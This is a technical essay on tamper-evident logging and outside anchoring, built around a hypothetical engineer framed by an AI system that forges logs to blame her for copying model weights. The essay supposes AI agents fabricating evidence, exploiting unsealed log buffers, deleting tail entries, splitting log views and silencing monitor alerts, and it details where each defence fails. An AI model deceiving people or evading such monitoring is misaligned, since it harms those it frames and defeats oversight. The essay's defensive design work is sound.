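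The most specific clue was the program's Rich header, a block of data in which Microsoft's development tools record the components and versions used to build a program. It was identical to the header of a known Lazarus program. Few people pay attention to this header, so a match seemed unlikely to be a coincidence or a disguise.

Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual C++ 6, from 1998, but the code contained traces of a version of Microsoft's tools from about 2010. Somebody had evidently copied the header from the Lazarus program.

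This removed the best evidence against North Korea but didn't show who was responsible. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and alleged that they had imitated Lazarus's code. Russia denied involvement. A similar finding could be enough for the engineer, because she needs to show that the evidence against her is unreliable, not which system copied the weights.

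### A more careful forger

The forgers made their mistakes where one detail had to be consistent with another, such as a document's date with its typeface's release date, or a program's header with its code. An AI system could avoid errors like these fairly easily. It could check every name in a forged plan against the plan's supposed year. If the makers of Olympic Destroyer had used the 1998 tools throughout, Kaspersky's comparison would have found no conflict.

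An AI agent might not need to backdate anything, either. If it copies a model's weights through an engineer's account, the log shows the right date and software version because the copying really happened then. The false trail would not contain the kind of error that discredited the Sledgehammer documents.

Wilson's case is closer to the engineer's, but his defence had an advantage that she might lack. NetWire had no legitimate reason to be on his laptop, so finding it was evidence of an intruder. If the company had installed a coding agent on the engineer's laptop, finding it there would not suggest that it had done anything wrong. Her experts would have to show what the agent did, and a level 2 adversary, which controls the whole machine, could delete many of the traces they needed. The failed clean-up on Swamy's computer suggests that deleting all the traces is hard, though an AI system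 might find more of them.

These cases show that investigators can catch careless forgers, sometimes after years. They are little help in estimating the share of forgers who get caught, because successful forgeries stay hidden.

Records that the forger cannot reach are more promising because they do not depend on the forger making a mistake. Fujitsu's error logs were useful to the sub-postmasters even though nobody had forged anything. Hundreds of sub-postmasters also had the same complaint, and it is hard to believe that so many people were stealing independently. An AI system that framed one engineer once would leave no such pattern. If copies of the same system framed people at several companies, there might be a pattern, but somebody would have to collect the cases, as Computer Weekly did in 2009.

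Access to the evidence seems to explain much of the difference in how quickly the truth came out. Security companies around the world had copies of Olympic Destroyer, so anyone with the skill could check Kaspersky's work. The sub-postmasters spent years trying to obtain records that the Post Office or Fujitsu held. An engineer who can see only her employer's summary of the logs is in much the same position as the sub-postmasters.

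But if her experts get the raw data, they will also find oddities that mean nothing. Clocks drift, programs crash, and some of the gaps in the transcripts from OpenAI's July incident came from resets that no agent had intended. A guilty engineer could point to any of these. An oddity helps the defence only if an honest system would rarely produce it, which is true of Calibri in a file dated 2003 but usually not of a missing log entry.

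Arsenal could recover the hibernation data only because it was still on the disk, though nobody had set out to preserve it. If the engineer's company wipes her laptop and gives it to somebody else after the alleged theft, it may destroy the only evidence that could clear her before anyone knows to look for it.

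## Making later changes to a log detectable

Somebody could change the raw logs before the engineer's company hands them to her experts. Since the 1990s, cryptographers have designed logs that make such changes detectable, and the 2026 proposals for recording what AI agents do mostly reuse those designs.

### Hash chains

Suppose that the file server logged three events on the night of the copy:

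1. At 02:14, the service account backup-7 opened a session.
2. At 02:16, backup-7 copied the weights to an outside server.
3. At 02:41, the session closed.

The server stores a hash with each entry and feeds it into the next one. If H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, then:

- h₁ = H(entry 1)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

Someone later replaces "backup-7" in the second entry with the engineer's account name. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones, which are typically 32 bytes long.

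| Entry | Hash stored that night | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | a940 | 18f3 |
| 3 | 53bd | e60a |

A checker who recomputes the chain from the start gets 18f3 for entry 2, where the log has a940. The checker then uses 18f3 to calculate the value for entry 3, so that entry doesn't match either, and neither would any later entry in a longer log.

However, computing a hash requires no secret, so whoever edited the entry can also overwrite a940 and 53bd with the new values, and the log will pass the check. This is quick even for a long log. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that checks agents' tool calls inside the operating system, took 0.73 microseconds to chain each record. At that speed, a program could rebuild a chain of a million records in under a second.

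Only somebody who had noted 53bd beforehand could tell that the log had changed. If an adversary can rewrite the whole file, a hash chain is therefore useful only when some part of the check is out of their reach, such as a secret key or an anchor held by an outsider.

### Replacing the key after every entry

A message authentication code (MAC) is a value computed from some data and a secret key. Anyone with the key can check the MAC, and producing one without the key is infeasible. If the file server attached a MAC to every entry, a program that could only write to the log file could not rebuild the chain. But a level 2 adversary, which controls the whole machine, would find the key there and use it.

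The way round this is to change the key after every entry and destroy the old one. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee were the first to define the property that this gives an audit log, which cryptographers call forward security. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, worked out a cheap way to achieve it. Their scheme has a logging machine that an attacker might take over and a trusted machine elsewhere that it contacts only now and then. The two machines share a starting key, A₀. For entry number j, with data Dⱼ, the logging machine does the following (leaving out the encryption that stops an intruder from reading old entries):

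1. It extends the hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ Dⱼ).
2. It authenticates the result with the current key: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
3. It computes the next key: Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).
4. It erases Aⱼ for good and keeps Dⱼ, Yⱼ and Zⱼ in the log.

Suppose an adversary takes over the machine just after entry 1,000. It finds A₁₀₀₁ in memory and can hash it to get A₁₀₀₂ and every key after that. But it can't recover earlier keys, because to get A₁₀₀₀ it would have to find the input that hashes to A₁₀₀₁. If it changes entry 400, Y₄₀₀ changes and so does every later value up to Y₁₀₀₀. It would need the erased keys A₄₀₀ to A₁₀₀₀ to produce matching MACs. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can derive all of those keys and will find that the MACs are wrong.

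Entries from 1,001 onwards have no protection, because the attacker has the right keys and can give false entries correct MACs. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no security measure could do better, since a machine under an attacker's control will log whatever the attacker wants. The last entry before the break-in is also exposed if the attacker gets in after the machine writes that entry but before it replaces the key.

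For the engineer, a lot depends on when the AI system took over the file server. If it did so on Tuesday and the log names her as the person who made a copy on Monday, correct MACs show that nobody has changed that entry since. If the copy was made on Wednesday, correct MACs are no evidence either way.

Anyone who holds A₀ can compute every key and forge the whole log. In most companies the trusted machine would be one of the company's own servers, and a level 3 adversary, which controls the company's administration, would control that server too. The engineer's expert would need A₀ to check the MACs, and could then also forge them. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography so that an outsider can verify a log without being able to write one. However, an adversary that controlled the logging machine from the start would still have held the keys that sign the log.

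Schneier and Kelsey thought their scheme was worth using only where a machine cannot send each entry to a safe place immediately. An office file server usually can, so there the scheme mainly covers the time between transmissions. They say the designer can adjust that interval. For example, if attackers might take over a machine every minute, it should send its entries at least once or twice a minute.

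Their scheme also detects deletion but can't prevent it. Preventing deletion requires a medium that a computer can write to but not erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

### History trees

Forward security assumes that the logging machine is trustworthy until some moment of failure. But nobody knows when that moment comes, as Crosby and Wallach point out in their slides for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They instead treat the log keeper as untrustworthy from the start and require it to prove to outside auditors that it has operated correctly. This suits the engineer better, since she may not trust her employer's log server at all.

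Auditors could do this with a hash chain, but each of them would eventually have to receive every entry. Crosby and Wallach used a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the idea with four records. Written out, the calculation is:

- a, b, c and d are the hashes of entries 1, 2, 3 and 4
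- ab = H(a ‖ b) and cd = H(c ‖ d)
- root = H(ab ‖ cd)

Changing any entry changes that entry's hash, the hash of its pair and finally the root. In Crosby and Wallach's history tree, the log keeper signs and publishes a new root whenever it adds an entry. It can then give two kinds of proof.

A membership proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the log keeper hands over the entry and the hashes d and ab. The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd to get the root. If the result matches the root that the log keeper signed, the entry is in the log as shown.

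This proof needed two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log with 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, besides the entry and the signed root. With a hash chain of the same length, the average proof would include about half of the chain's hashes, or almost 17 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype held 80 million events and proved membership in about 3,100 bytes. A hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes for the same proof.

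A consistency proof shows that the log keeper has only added to the log since an earlier root. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a log that grows from three entries to seven. The log keeper supplies five hashes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one for entry 3, one for entry 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor computes the old root from the first two hashes, treating the remaining places as empty, and then computes the new root from all five. If both match the signed roots, the auditor knows, without reading any entries, that the first three are the same in both versions of the log.

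The log keeper can also use the tree to prove that a search left nothing out, which could matter a great deal to an engineer who would otherwise depend on her employer's selection. Each point in the tree can carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the size of the largest transfer. The engineer's expert could then ask for every transfer above 100 gigabytes that week, whichever account made it. The log keeper may skip a branch only if its summary shows that its largest transfer was no larger than that, and the hashes cover the summaries too. However, a company has to choose what to summarise when it sets up the log, so it could not offer this proof later if it had left out transfer sizes.

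Speed isn't much of an obstacle. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

Somebody must also audit the log, which is the harder requirement. If a log keeper knows that nobody will check a certain root, it can sign that root, replace the entry it was signed for and carry on, and its later roots will all be consistent with one another. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could save effort by checking a random selection of roots, because a log keeper that tampered regularly would almost certainly be caught. If auditors checked 1% of roots, a log keeper that replaced 500 entries in this way would go undetected less than 1% of the time. But one replaced entry may be enough to frame somebody, and a log keeper that replaced only one would go undetected 99% of the time.

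The auditors must also have obtained a root before the tampering, and they must compare their roots with each other, since a dishonest log keeper can show different logs to different people. A company that keeps its own roots and audits itself meets neither condition, because both depend on outsiders.

### What gets past the checks

An adversary can delete entries from the end of a log without breaking the chain. If the engineer's server logged 1,000 entries and somebody deletes the last ten, the other 990 still form a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across several organisations, reports a short test that included such deletions. Its log detected every change to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments, and every forged signature. It did not detect deletions from the end, because the log did not record how long the chain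 should be.

Schneier and Kelsey deal with this by having the logging machine write a final entry when it closes the log and then destroy the last key. An intruder who arrives later cannot shorten the log and write a new ending, because the key needed to write one no longer exists. A log that is still open has no final entry. If the logging machine stops reporting, the trusted machine can detect a problem but may be unable to tell an attack from a power cut.

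An adversary can also act after an event but before its entry is sealed, that is, before the log's protection applies to the entry.

In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed that a log entry can be left unprotected for a short time after it is created. The operating system passes each new entry through buffers, where it can wait for a few hundred milliseconds, and an attacker who becomes administrator in that time can remove the entry. The secure logs that existed by 2020 all assumed that entries were protected as soon as they were created.

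The interval before entries are protected is often longer. According to *HardLog*, a 2022 design for a separate device that stores logs, existing systems protect entries in batches, for example after tens of seconds, because sending each one to safe storage immediately would slow the computer too much. A program could easily exploit even a few hundred milliseconds, though a person at a keyboard would struggle to. The entries at risk are also the most valuable, because the last things a machine logs before an attacker takes control record the break-in. The engineer's log could be intact except for the missing entry that showed how another program got into her session.

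Agent logs could mostly avoid this delay. An ordinary computer logs a huge number of small events, whereas an agent makes relatively few tool calls and usually waits seconds for its model between them. The checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* took about 174 microseconds for a request with one tool call, or roughly 0.02% of a one-second model call. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), another design for securing agents, extending a hash chain took less than 15 microseconds and signing took about 102. *Proof of Execution* (2026) added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, including 0.8 to seal the record.

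Even so, some of these designs leave a delay between an event and its record reaching storage. *Authenticated Workflows* writes its audit log through buffers, after the event. *Governed MCP* keeps about 30,000 records in memory before it starts moving the oldest to storage. At one decision every ten seconds, that buffer would take about three and a half days to fill. Saving a hash to storage at every decision would take about a millisecond, which *Governed MCP* postpones as too slow. But its check on the meaning of a tool call takes 358 milliseconds, so the extra write would lengthen a fully checked call by less than 0.3%. The added time might matter more on a server that handled thousands of agents.

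Sealing entries faster does not help if they were false from the start. Dai and colleagues' harness wrote false records into a chain that passed verification every time, and a MAC or a signed root would not have exposed them either. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious program can insert garbage, and that their design ensures only that nobody can later hide or alter what was logged.

Sealing still makes lying riskier. An adversary that writes a false entry has to settle on its story at once, before it knows what the badge log or the network equipment will show. A week later, it can't change the recorded time of the transfer to an hour when the engineer was in the building.

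A true entry made with stolen credentials doesn't even carry that risk, and it will pass every one of these checks.

### Proposals for agent logs

Agents' records have so far had little of this protection. Nian and colleagues surveyed earlier work on making agents auditable and found only two approaches that gave records any cryptographic protection. Two proposals to change this are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. A draft is not a standard, and it lapses after six months at most. Its authors can change or abandon it at any time, and the IETF says it should be cited only as work in progress.

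*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a hash-chained log of an agent's tool calls, decisions and errors. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires in February 2027. Signatures are optional, and the signing procedure uses the agent's own private key. The agent, or any program that obtained its key, could therefore sign a false record of what the agent did.

The draft partly recognises this. It allows an agent to write its own log at the two lowest trust levels. Above those, it recommends, but does not require, that a separate component, such as a gateway that the agent's traffic passes through, write the entries and sign them with a different key. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with a later passage, which says that where signatures are present, only records signed by the agent's key are valid. Sharif argues that a separate component has no incentive to omit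 or alter records. That is reasonable for an honest gateway, but a level 3 adversary would control the gateway and have a strong incentive to do both.

A better feature of the draft is that, for high-risk systems, it requires a record of the authorisation before an agent changes anything outside itself, and a second record of the result. If the gateway also seals the first record before it lets the action proceed, the agent can't act and then remove that record while it is still in a buffer.

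The draft is weaker on how sessions end. A session should finish with a closing record that includes the number of entries, which would reveal whether the last ones were missing. But if an agent stops abnormally, a monitoring system should write a substitute closing record that gives the cause as crash recovery. If somebody deleted the last entries and the closing record, the monitoring system might therefore record that the agent had crashed.

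An adversary could also exploit deletions made for privacy. European data protection law sometimes requires a company to erase personal data, so the draft lets it replace an entry with a "tombstone" that gives the time and reason for the deletion. The next entry contains the hash of the original, so the replacement breaks the chain. The tombstone stores that hash so that a checker can accept the break. An adversary with write access could erase the entry that clears the engineer, cite privacy law, and copy the old hash into the tombstone. The engineer's expert would see that an entry was gone but not what it had contained, and the section on tombstones doesn't require a signature from whoever ordered the deletion.

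Even intact entries contain only hashes of an agent's inputs, outputs and reasoning. If the company kept a copy of the original material elsewhere, investigators can use the hashes to check that it is unaltered, but they can't recover the material from them. The draft also recommends keeping the log of a high-risk system for at least 12 months, but forensic work can start later than that. In the Bhima Koregaon case, Rona Wilson's defence engaged its forensic experts more than two years after police had taken his laptop.

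Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, take the opposite approach to content and keep the messages, tool calls and results, and the agent's reasoning where it is available. The February version of their draft expired on 29 August 2026. Its first goal is to assure people that a recorded conversation is the one that occurred. The draft wraps a record in a digital signature, but a signature can support that goal only if whoever holds the key observed the conversation independently. If the agent's own software assembles and signs the record, the signature shows only that the software signed that version of events. A record can also hold a whole session, and if the software signs it only at the end, anything in it can be changed before then.

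The best-known performance figure comes from Nian and colleagues, who report that a tool called Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each of 1,000 tool calls. For one call in a hundred, the added delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis intercepts a call before it runs, scans it for signs of danger, applies the operator's rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Logging accounts for only part of the 8.3 milliseconds, which cover the whole interception. The result shows that an operator could record calls before they run without a prohibitive delay.

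They don't show that the record would survive an attack. Nian and colleagues give Aegis the top grade on their scale for evidence integrity. That grade requires signed entries but doesn't depend on who holds the key. If the key stays in a gateway on a separate machine, an agent confined to its own workload can't forge an entry. If the key is on the agent's machine, a level 2 adversary can sign any entry, and the log would still keep its top grade. *Proof of Execution* says that its measurements "confirm the mechanism, not a security property", and its tests left out adversaries who could forge the gateway's signature or the recorder's seal.

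### What the engineer could prove

Suppose the engineer's company uses a history tree and sends the signed root to an outside party every midnight. The weights leave the company on 3 March, and the company accuses her in April. Her expert asks for a membership proof of the transfer entry under the first root sent after the transfer, and for a consistency proof between that root and the latest one.

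If the company can't produce the consistency proof, somebody has changed or removed an entry since that midnight. If only the account name in the transfer entry was changed, the expert might even be able to recover the original by trying each of the company's account names until the calculation gave the March root again. With a few thousand accounts, this would take a computer well under a second. A match would show that the account name used to be backup-7, but not who changed it.

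The expert can also expose an entry that somebody invented after the accusation and backdated to 3 March, because it would have no membership proof under the March root.

If the company produces both proofs, the entry has named the engineer's account since midnight on 3 March at the latest. The proofs rule out a later edit, but they don't show that she copied the weights. The server may have written a false entry that evening, or a program may have used her token, in which case the entry correctly names her account.

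## Lodging proof of the log with outside parties

The engineer's expert relies on a root that the company sent to an outside party at midnight, and has to get it directly from that party. If the company supplies both the log and the root, it can alter the log and supply a root that matches the altered version.

### Split views

Suppose an AI system that controls the company's log servers keeps two versions of the log. It shows the company's auditor a version in which backup-7 copied the weights, and the engineer's expert a version in which her account did. It signs a root for each version every night and never edits an old entry in either, so both pass every consistency proof. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) calls this a split view.

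The auditor and the expert could expose the split by comparing their signed roots, which cannot both belong to one log. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) points out that anyone who receives such a pair can see that the log keeper has cheated. But a level 3 adversary also runs the company's email, so it could swap the roots in transit.

Signing the emails doesn't solve this. Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh (2026) explain in *Fortress* that each person first needs the other's genuine public key, and a server that distributes keys can hand out false ones. They argue that if users can lose and replace their keys, no protocol can rule out a split view without some contact outside the server's channels. Their design needs only one such contact per replacement, for example two people meeting to scan a code from a phone. It also assumes that every user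 is always online, and they don't consider it ready to deploy. Earlier designs mostly rely on a public bulletin board, a blockchain or a separate channel between auditors.

### From linked certificates to newspaper advertisements

An anchor commits the log keeper to one version of the log at a known time, before anyone has a reason to dispute it. The idea goes back to *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which starts with a service that keeps a dated copy of each customer's document. The service would see every document and need room to store them all, and it could help a dishonest customer by recording a false date.

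If the customer sends only a hash, the service never sees the document and has much less to store. To prevent false dates, Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates together. Each one contains the customer's hash, the time, and details of the previous certificate. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer whether theirs refers to it, and then ask the customer after that. To backdate a document, the service would have to change certificates that other people already hold.

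Haber and Stornetta thought only one fraud was possible in their time-stamping scheme, a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Faking one would have taken a lot of work in 1991, but an AI system could probably invent thousands of customers and reply to the challenger as each of them.

Publishing the hashes removes the need to question customers. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed combining many customers' hashes in a tree and printing the root in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. *Digital Timestamping* (1994), a mailing-list post, gives the Sunday *New York Times* as an example and calls such an advertisement a "widely witnessed event", the inventors' term. An adversary can't change a printed page in a library by controlling computers,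 but might change the online archive that most people would consult instead.

### How often to anchor

An anchor protects only the entries that existed when the log keeper lodged it. If a company logs 500 events a second and anchors once a minute, an adversary can rewrite up to 30,000 recent entries without contradicting any anchor. With one anchor a day, the figure is 43.2 million, and with a weekly newspaper advertisement, it is about 302 million. According to a message quoted by May (1994), the inventors' service soon planned to shorten its interval, closing its trees more than once a minute and making the roots widely available.

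In the engineer case, backup-7 copied the weights at 02:16. If the company anchors the log at midnight, an adversary has almost 22 hours to put the engineer's name in the entry, compared with at most 60 seconds if the company anchors it every minute.

How much the shorter interval helps depends on when the adversary decides to blame her. Haber and Stornetta argued that routine time-stamping suits business records because by the time a company learns which documents incriminate it, it is too late to alter them. This works well against an employer who starts looking for someone to blame in April. An AI system that planned the theft can identify the entry that matters at 02:16 and could easily alter it within a minute.

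An anchor also shows only the latest time an entry could have been written. To show the earliest time, Bayer and colleagues suggest including something nobody could have predicted. The company could copy the outside party's last signed receipt into the log every minute, so that each entry falls between two receipts. The receipts show when the company logged an event, but the event may have happened earlier.

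An anchor also becomes doubtful if somebody finds a way to forge matches for the hash function it used. Bayer and colleagues recommend lodging the record and its old certificate together under a newer hash function before that happens, correcting their earlier advice to renew only the certificate. This could matter in a dispute that lasts as long as the Post Office's.

### Certificate Transparency

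The largest working example of these ideas is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record website certificates and are run by several independent organisations. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, which are files that show a browser which public key belongs to a site. In 2011 somebody hacked the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack led to Certificate Transparency. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed proof that at least two logs have accepted it. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* shows one log with more than 1.5 billion certificates, growing by about 428,000 an hour.

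Monitors read the logs and look for certificates that a site's owner never requested. Witnesses, which are newer, store the last root they saw from a log and sign a new one only after checking a proof that the log has added entries without changing old ones. They don't check the contents of the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that monitors need witnesses to ensure everybody sees the same log. A monitor could read every entry it was given and still miss a false certificate if the log keeper left it out of the monitor's version.

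A case reported in September 2025 showed both the system's value and its weak point. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a public mailing list that the Croatian authority Fina had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps computers find websites. Cloudflare had not authorised the certificates and eventually counted twelve, the first from February 2024. Fina said they were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anybody had misused them.

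The evidence had been public for more than 18 months. Cloudflare sells monitoring to other companies and runs logs, but its own alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. It had not turned alerts on for all its sites because it received too many to review by hand. Two people reported the problem privately, but Cloudflare's staff misfiled both reports.

Cloudflare calls the detection lucky because Fina didn't have to log the certificates, as most programs that use this service don't require proof of logging. The Chrome browser has since introduced a rule that authorities must log every certificate from 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert (2026). But Chrome did not trust Fina by default, so this rule might not have made a difference here.

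A company that wants the same protection for its own log needs somebody to read it. In the engineer case, the engineer is the best person to do this, since only she knows what she did. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about people who must check which encryption keys a server lists under their names. If the company had sent the engineer a daily list of the sensitive actions logged under her account, she could have objected on 4 March, while the traces on her laptop were fresh. The list would have to be short, or she would soon ignore it, and it would have to reach her without passing through systems the adversary controls.

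### How many witnesses have to sign

One witness can show that a log has only grown, but it can't rule out a split view, because the log keeper may show other witnesses a different version. A company can therefore use several witnesses and tell everyone to reject a root unless enough witnesses have signed it.

If there are n witnesses and each version of the log needs signatures from t of them, two conflicting versions need 2t signatures in total, so at least 2t − n witnesses must sign both. With n = 10 and t = 7, that is 4. An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions, so the log keeper can get both accepted only if at least four witnesses are dishonest or have lost control of their keys.

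The requirement also lets witnesses block the log. If four of the ten refuse to sign, only six signatures remain, too few to approve a new root. In general, blocking takes n − t + 1 witnesses.

| Signatures required, out of 10 | Witnesses needed to pass two versions | Witnesses needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

Requiring one more signature raises the number of corrupt witnesses needed to create a split view by two and lowers the number needed to block the log by one. When seven signatures are required, an adversary needs four corrupt witnesses for either attack.

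Meiklejohn and colleagues prove a version of this result and work out how reliable the witnesses must be. If three of the ten are hostile and stay silent, the other seven must all be online at once. If each is online 90% of the time and their outages are unrelated, the log will get its seven signatures on only about 48% of attempts. It can try again, but entries logged in the meantime are unprotected. Requiring six signatures would raise the figure to about 85%, but two corrupt witnesses could then get a split view accepted.

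The right number depends on what happens when signatures are missing. If the company keeps working, a blocked log means a longer period without protection, which is bad but recoverable. A stricter company could refuse to release the weights until enough witnesses had signed a log entry recording the request. In simulations by Meiklejohn and colleagues, enough witnesses accepted a new root in 0.3 to 3.1 seconds on average, depending on their number and reliability, and collecting their signatures took about 0.2 seconds more. That delay would hardly matter for a large transfer, but under the stricter policy four hostile witnesses could stop the company's work, and a level 2 adversary on the file server could skip the check.

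Everyone who checks the log must also use the same list of witnesses. If the auditor trusts one set of ten and the engineer's expert trusts a different ten, the log keeper can show each set a different version of the log, even if all twenty witnesses behave honestly. The expert should not take the list from the company.

### Witnessing in 2025 and 2026

Certificate Transparency ran for years with little protection against split views. In 2020 Meiklejohn and colleagues found almost no method being used in practice to compare the versions of a log that different people saw.

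That has started to change. According to transparency-dev's release notes, logs running its TesseraCT software can now publish roots with witnesses' signatures. But much of the witness network is still experimental. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness and a staging witness, used for trials before full service, and a production witness that is under construction.

Sigsum, a project for logging signatures on software and other files, already uses witnesses. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes its first ready-made policy for production use, which relies on two logs and three witnesses.

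Google plans to build the idea into Chrome through a new kind of certificate. Today an authority issues a certificate and then submits it to logs. Under the Internet-Draft *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the authority first adds the certificate to its own log, and other organisations then sign the log. According to *Welcome to mtcs@* (DeBlasio, 2026), Chrome will require signatures from the authority and one mirror, a witness that also keeps a public copy of the log. A different organisation must run the mirror. DeBlasio gives early 2027 as the date for the full launch but says none of the details are final.

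With two mirrors and a threshold of one signature (t = 1), 2t − n is zero, so a dishonest authority could have two honest mirrors each sign a different version. The public copies protect against this because anyone who compared them would find two conflicting versions, both signed by the authority. A company could not make a confidential log public in this way, so it would need a higher threshold.

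### Ten witnesses that count as one

The arithmetic holds only if an adversary has to corrupt each witness separately. If all ten run on one cloud provider, an adversary that controls the provider may be able to use all ten keys, in which case requiring seven signatures protects no better than requiring one.

Some existing witnesses share a parent company or a team with each other, or a machine with logs. Different companies run the three witnesses in Sigsum's policy, but Rudberg notes that they all have the same parent and calls this a weakness. transparency.dev reports 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world, with a single team, TrustFabric, behind all of them. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a trial witness that runs in the same process as its operator's trial logs, on a machine that also hosts its production logs.

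Shared software causes problems even without an attack. Sigsum told every user of its installation package to upgrade one component because of bugs in the tools for running witnesses. In September 2025, IPng retired a certificate log after a bug in TesseraCT put incorrect data into it.

With ten witnesses and seven signatures, no more than three witnesses should share anything that one adversary could seize or one mistake could break. The company needs at least four groups in each of these respects:

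- **Country.** One government or court should not be able to compel four witnesses.
- **Supplier.** This covers cloud providers, the makers of any key-storage hardware, and parent companies.
- **Software.** Witnesses should run separately written programs, because the same bug or poisoned update reaches every copy of one program.
- **Staff.** No administrator should hold the keys to four witnesses, and neither should an AI agent. If the operators all let the same AI model manage their machines, that model is a shared administrator.

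Four separately written witness programs may be harder to find than four cloud providers. Shared settings are also easy to overlook. IPng's and Geomys's witnesses both update their lists of logs automatically from witness-network.org, so somebody who controlled those lists might be able to drop a company's log from many witnesses at once.

Even this spread protects against only one failure at a time. An adversary that controls one cloud provider and one witness program could control six witnesses, if the two groups of three don't overlap. A level 4 adversary may have that much control. Even requiring eight signatures would not then prevent a split view, since the six witnesses can sign both versions of the log. Requiring nine would prevent it, but any two witnesses could then block the log by not signing.

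In Haber and Stornetta's second scheme, the document's own hash picks the witnesses from a large pool, so a forger can't choose them. If half the pool is corrupt and each document needs 20 witnesses, a forger must try about a million versions of the document before the hash picks only corrupt ones. A computer could do this quickly, but requiring 60 witnesses raises the number to about a billion billion. The scheme still fails if one provider hosts the whole pool.

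### What outsiders learn

A company's security log contains names, file paths and perhaps trade secrets, but witnesses need to see only roots and a few other hashes. Haber and Stornetta gave the secret formula for Coca-Cola as an example of something its owner could time-stamp without revealing it.

An outsider who knows everything in an entry except the account name can still work out the name from that entry's hash by trying each employee's name. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to every entry before hashing it, and keeping those numbers for the experts who will later check the log. Witnesses will also learn how fast the log is growing, which could reveal something about the company's activity.

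### False entries and missing anchors

An anchor shows that a statement existed by a certain time, not that the statement is true. If the file server wrote the engineer's name at 02:16 because an AI system told it to, ten honest witnesses would sign the root at 02:17, and their signatures would make the false entry look more trustworthy.

An adversary can also get around anchoring by pausing it. It could stop the company's anchors at 02:10, copy the weights at 02:16, rewrite the new entries and resume anchoring at 02:45. All the later proofs would pass, because they compare only the roots that the company lodged. A missing anchor must therefore set off an alarm, and everyone should treat entries from the gap as unprotected.

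The outside party that receives the anchors should raise the alarm, because a level 3 adversary could silence an alarm inside the company. OpenAI's agents did something similar in October 2026 when they emptied the recipient lists for a monitor's alerts. The outside party should contact a person, preferably through a channel that the company's administrators don't control.

Most alarms will have innocent causes. The certificate authority Certainly found that 5,868 certificates it issued on 1 and 2 April 2026 lacked some or all of the expected entries in its internal audit log. A test of how many certificates it could issue had overwhelmed the logging system. Nobody noticed until the annual audit. An adversary might be able to cause the same failure deliberately by flooding a log before acting.

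Outages would also cause false alarms. The large certificate log that Cloudflare measured had an average uptime of 93%. If a company anchored every minute with one service that reliable, it would miss about 100 anchors a day, and its staff would soon start ignoring the alarms. If it used three such services and raised an alarm only when all three received nothing, it would average about one false alarm every two days, assuming the outages were unrelated.

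Browsers are stricter and reject certificates that lack proof of logging. *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* reports that 16 authorities mishandled a routine change of logs within a week, and that some or all major browsers rejected the certificates they issued. Those rejections gave the authorities a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. A log that goes silent is also harder to use as evidence against its keeper than one that shows different versions to different parties, because silence leaves no pair of conflicting signatures. The company should therefore agree in advance how long a gap may last before it stops sensitive transfers and calls in outside investigators.

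## Records rooted in hardware

Witnesses will sign a root that covers a false entry, because they can't see what software the file server was running when it wrote the engineer's name. Hardware can supply some of that information. It can also hold a key that software cannot read, keep a counter that only counts up, or store entries on a medium that nobody can rewrite.

Holding a key in hardware stops an adversary from copying it but not from using it. A level 2 adversary on the file server can send a false entry to the chip that holds the key, and the chip will sign it. Once the company regains control of the server, the adversary can no longer sign entries, because it has no copy of the key.

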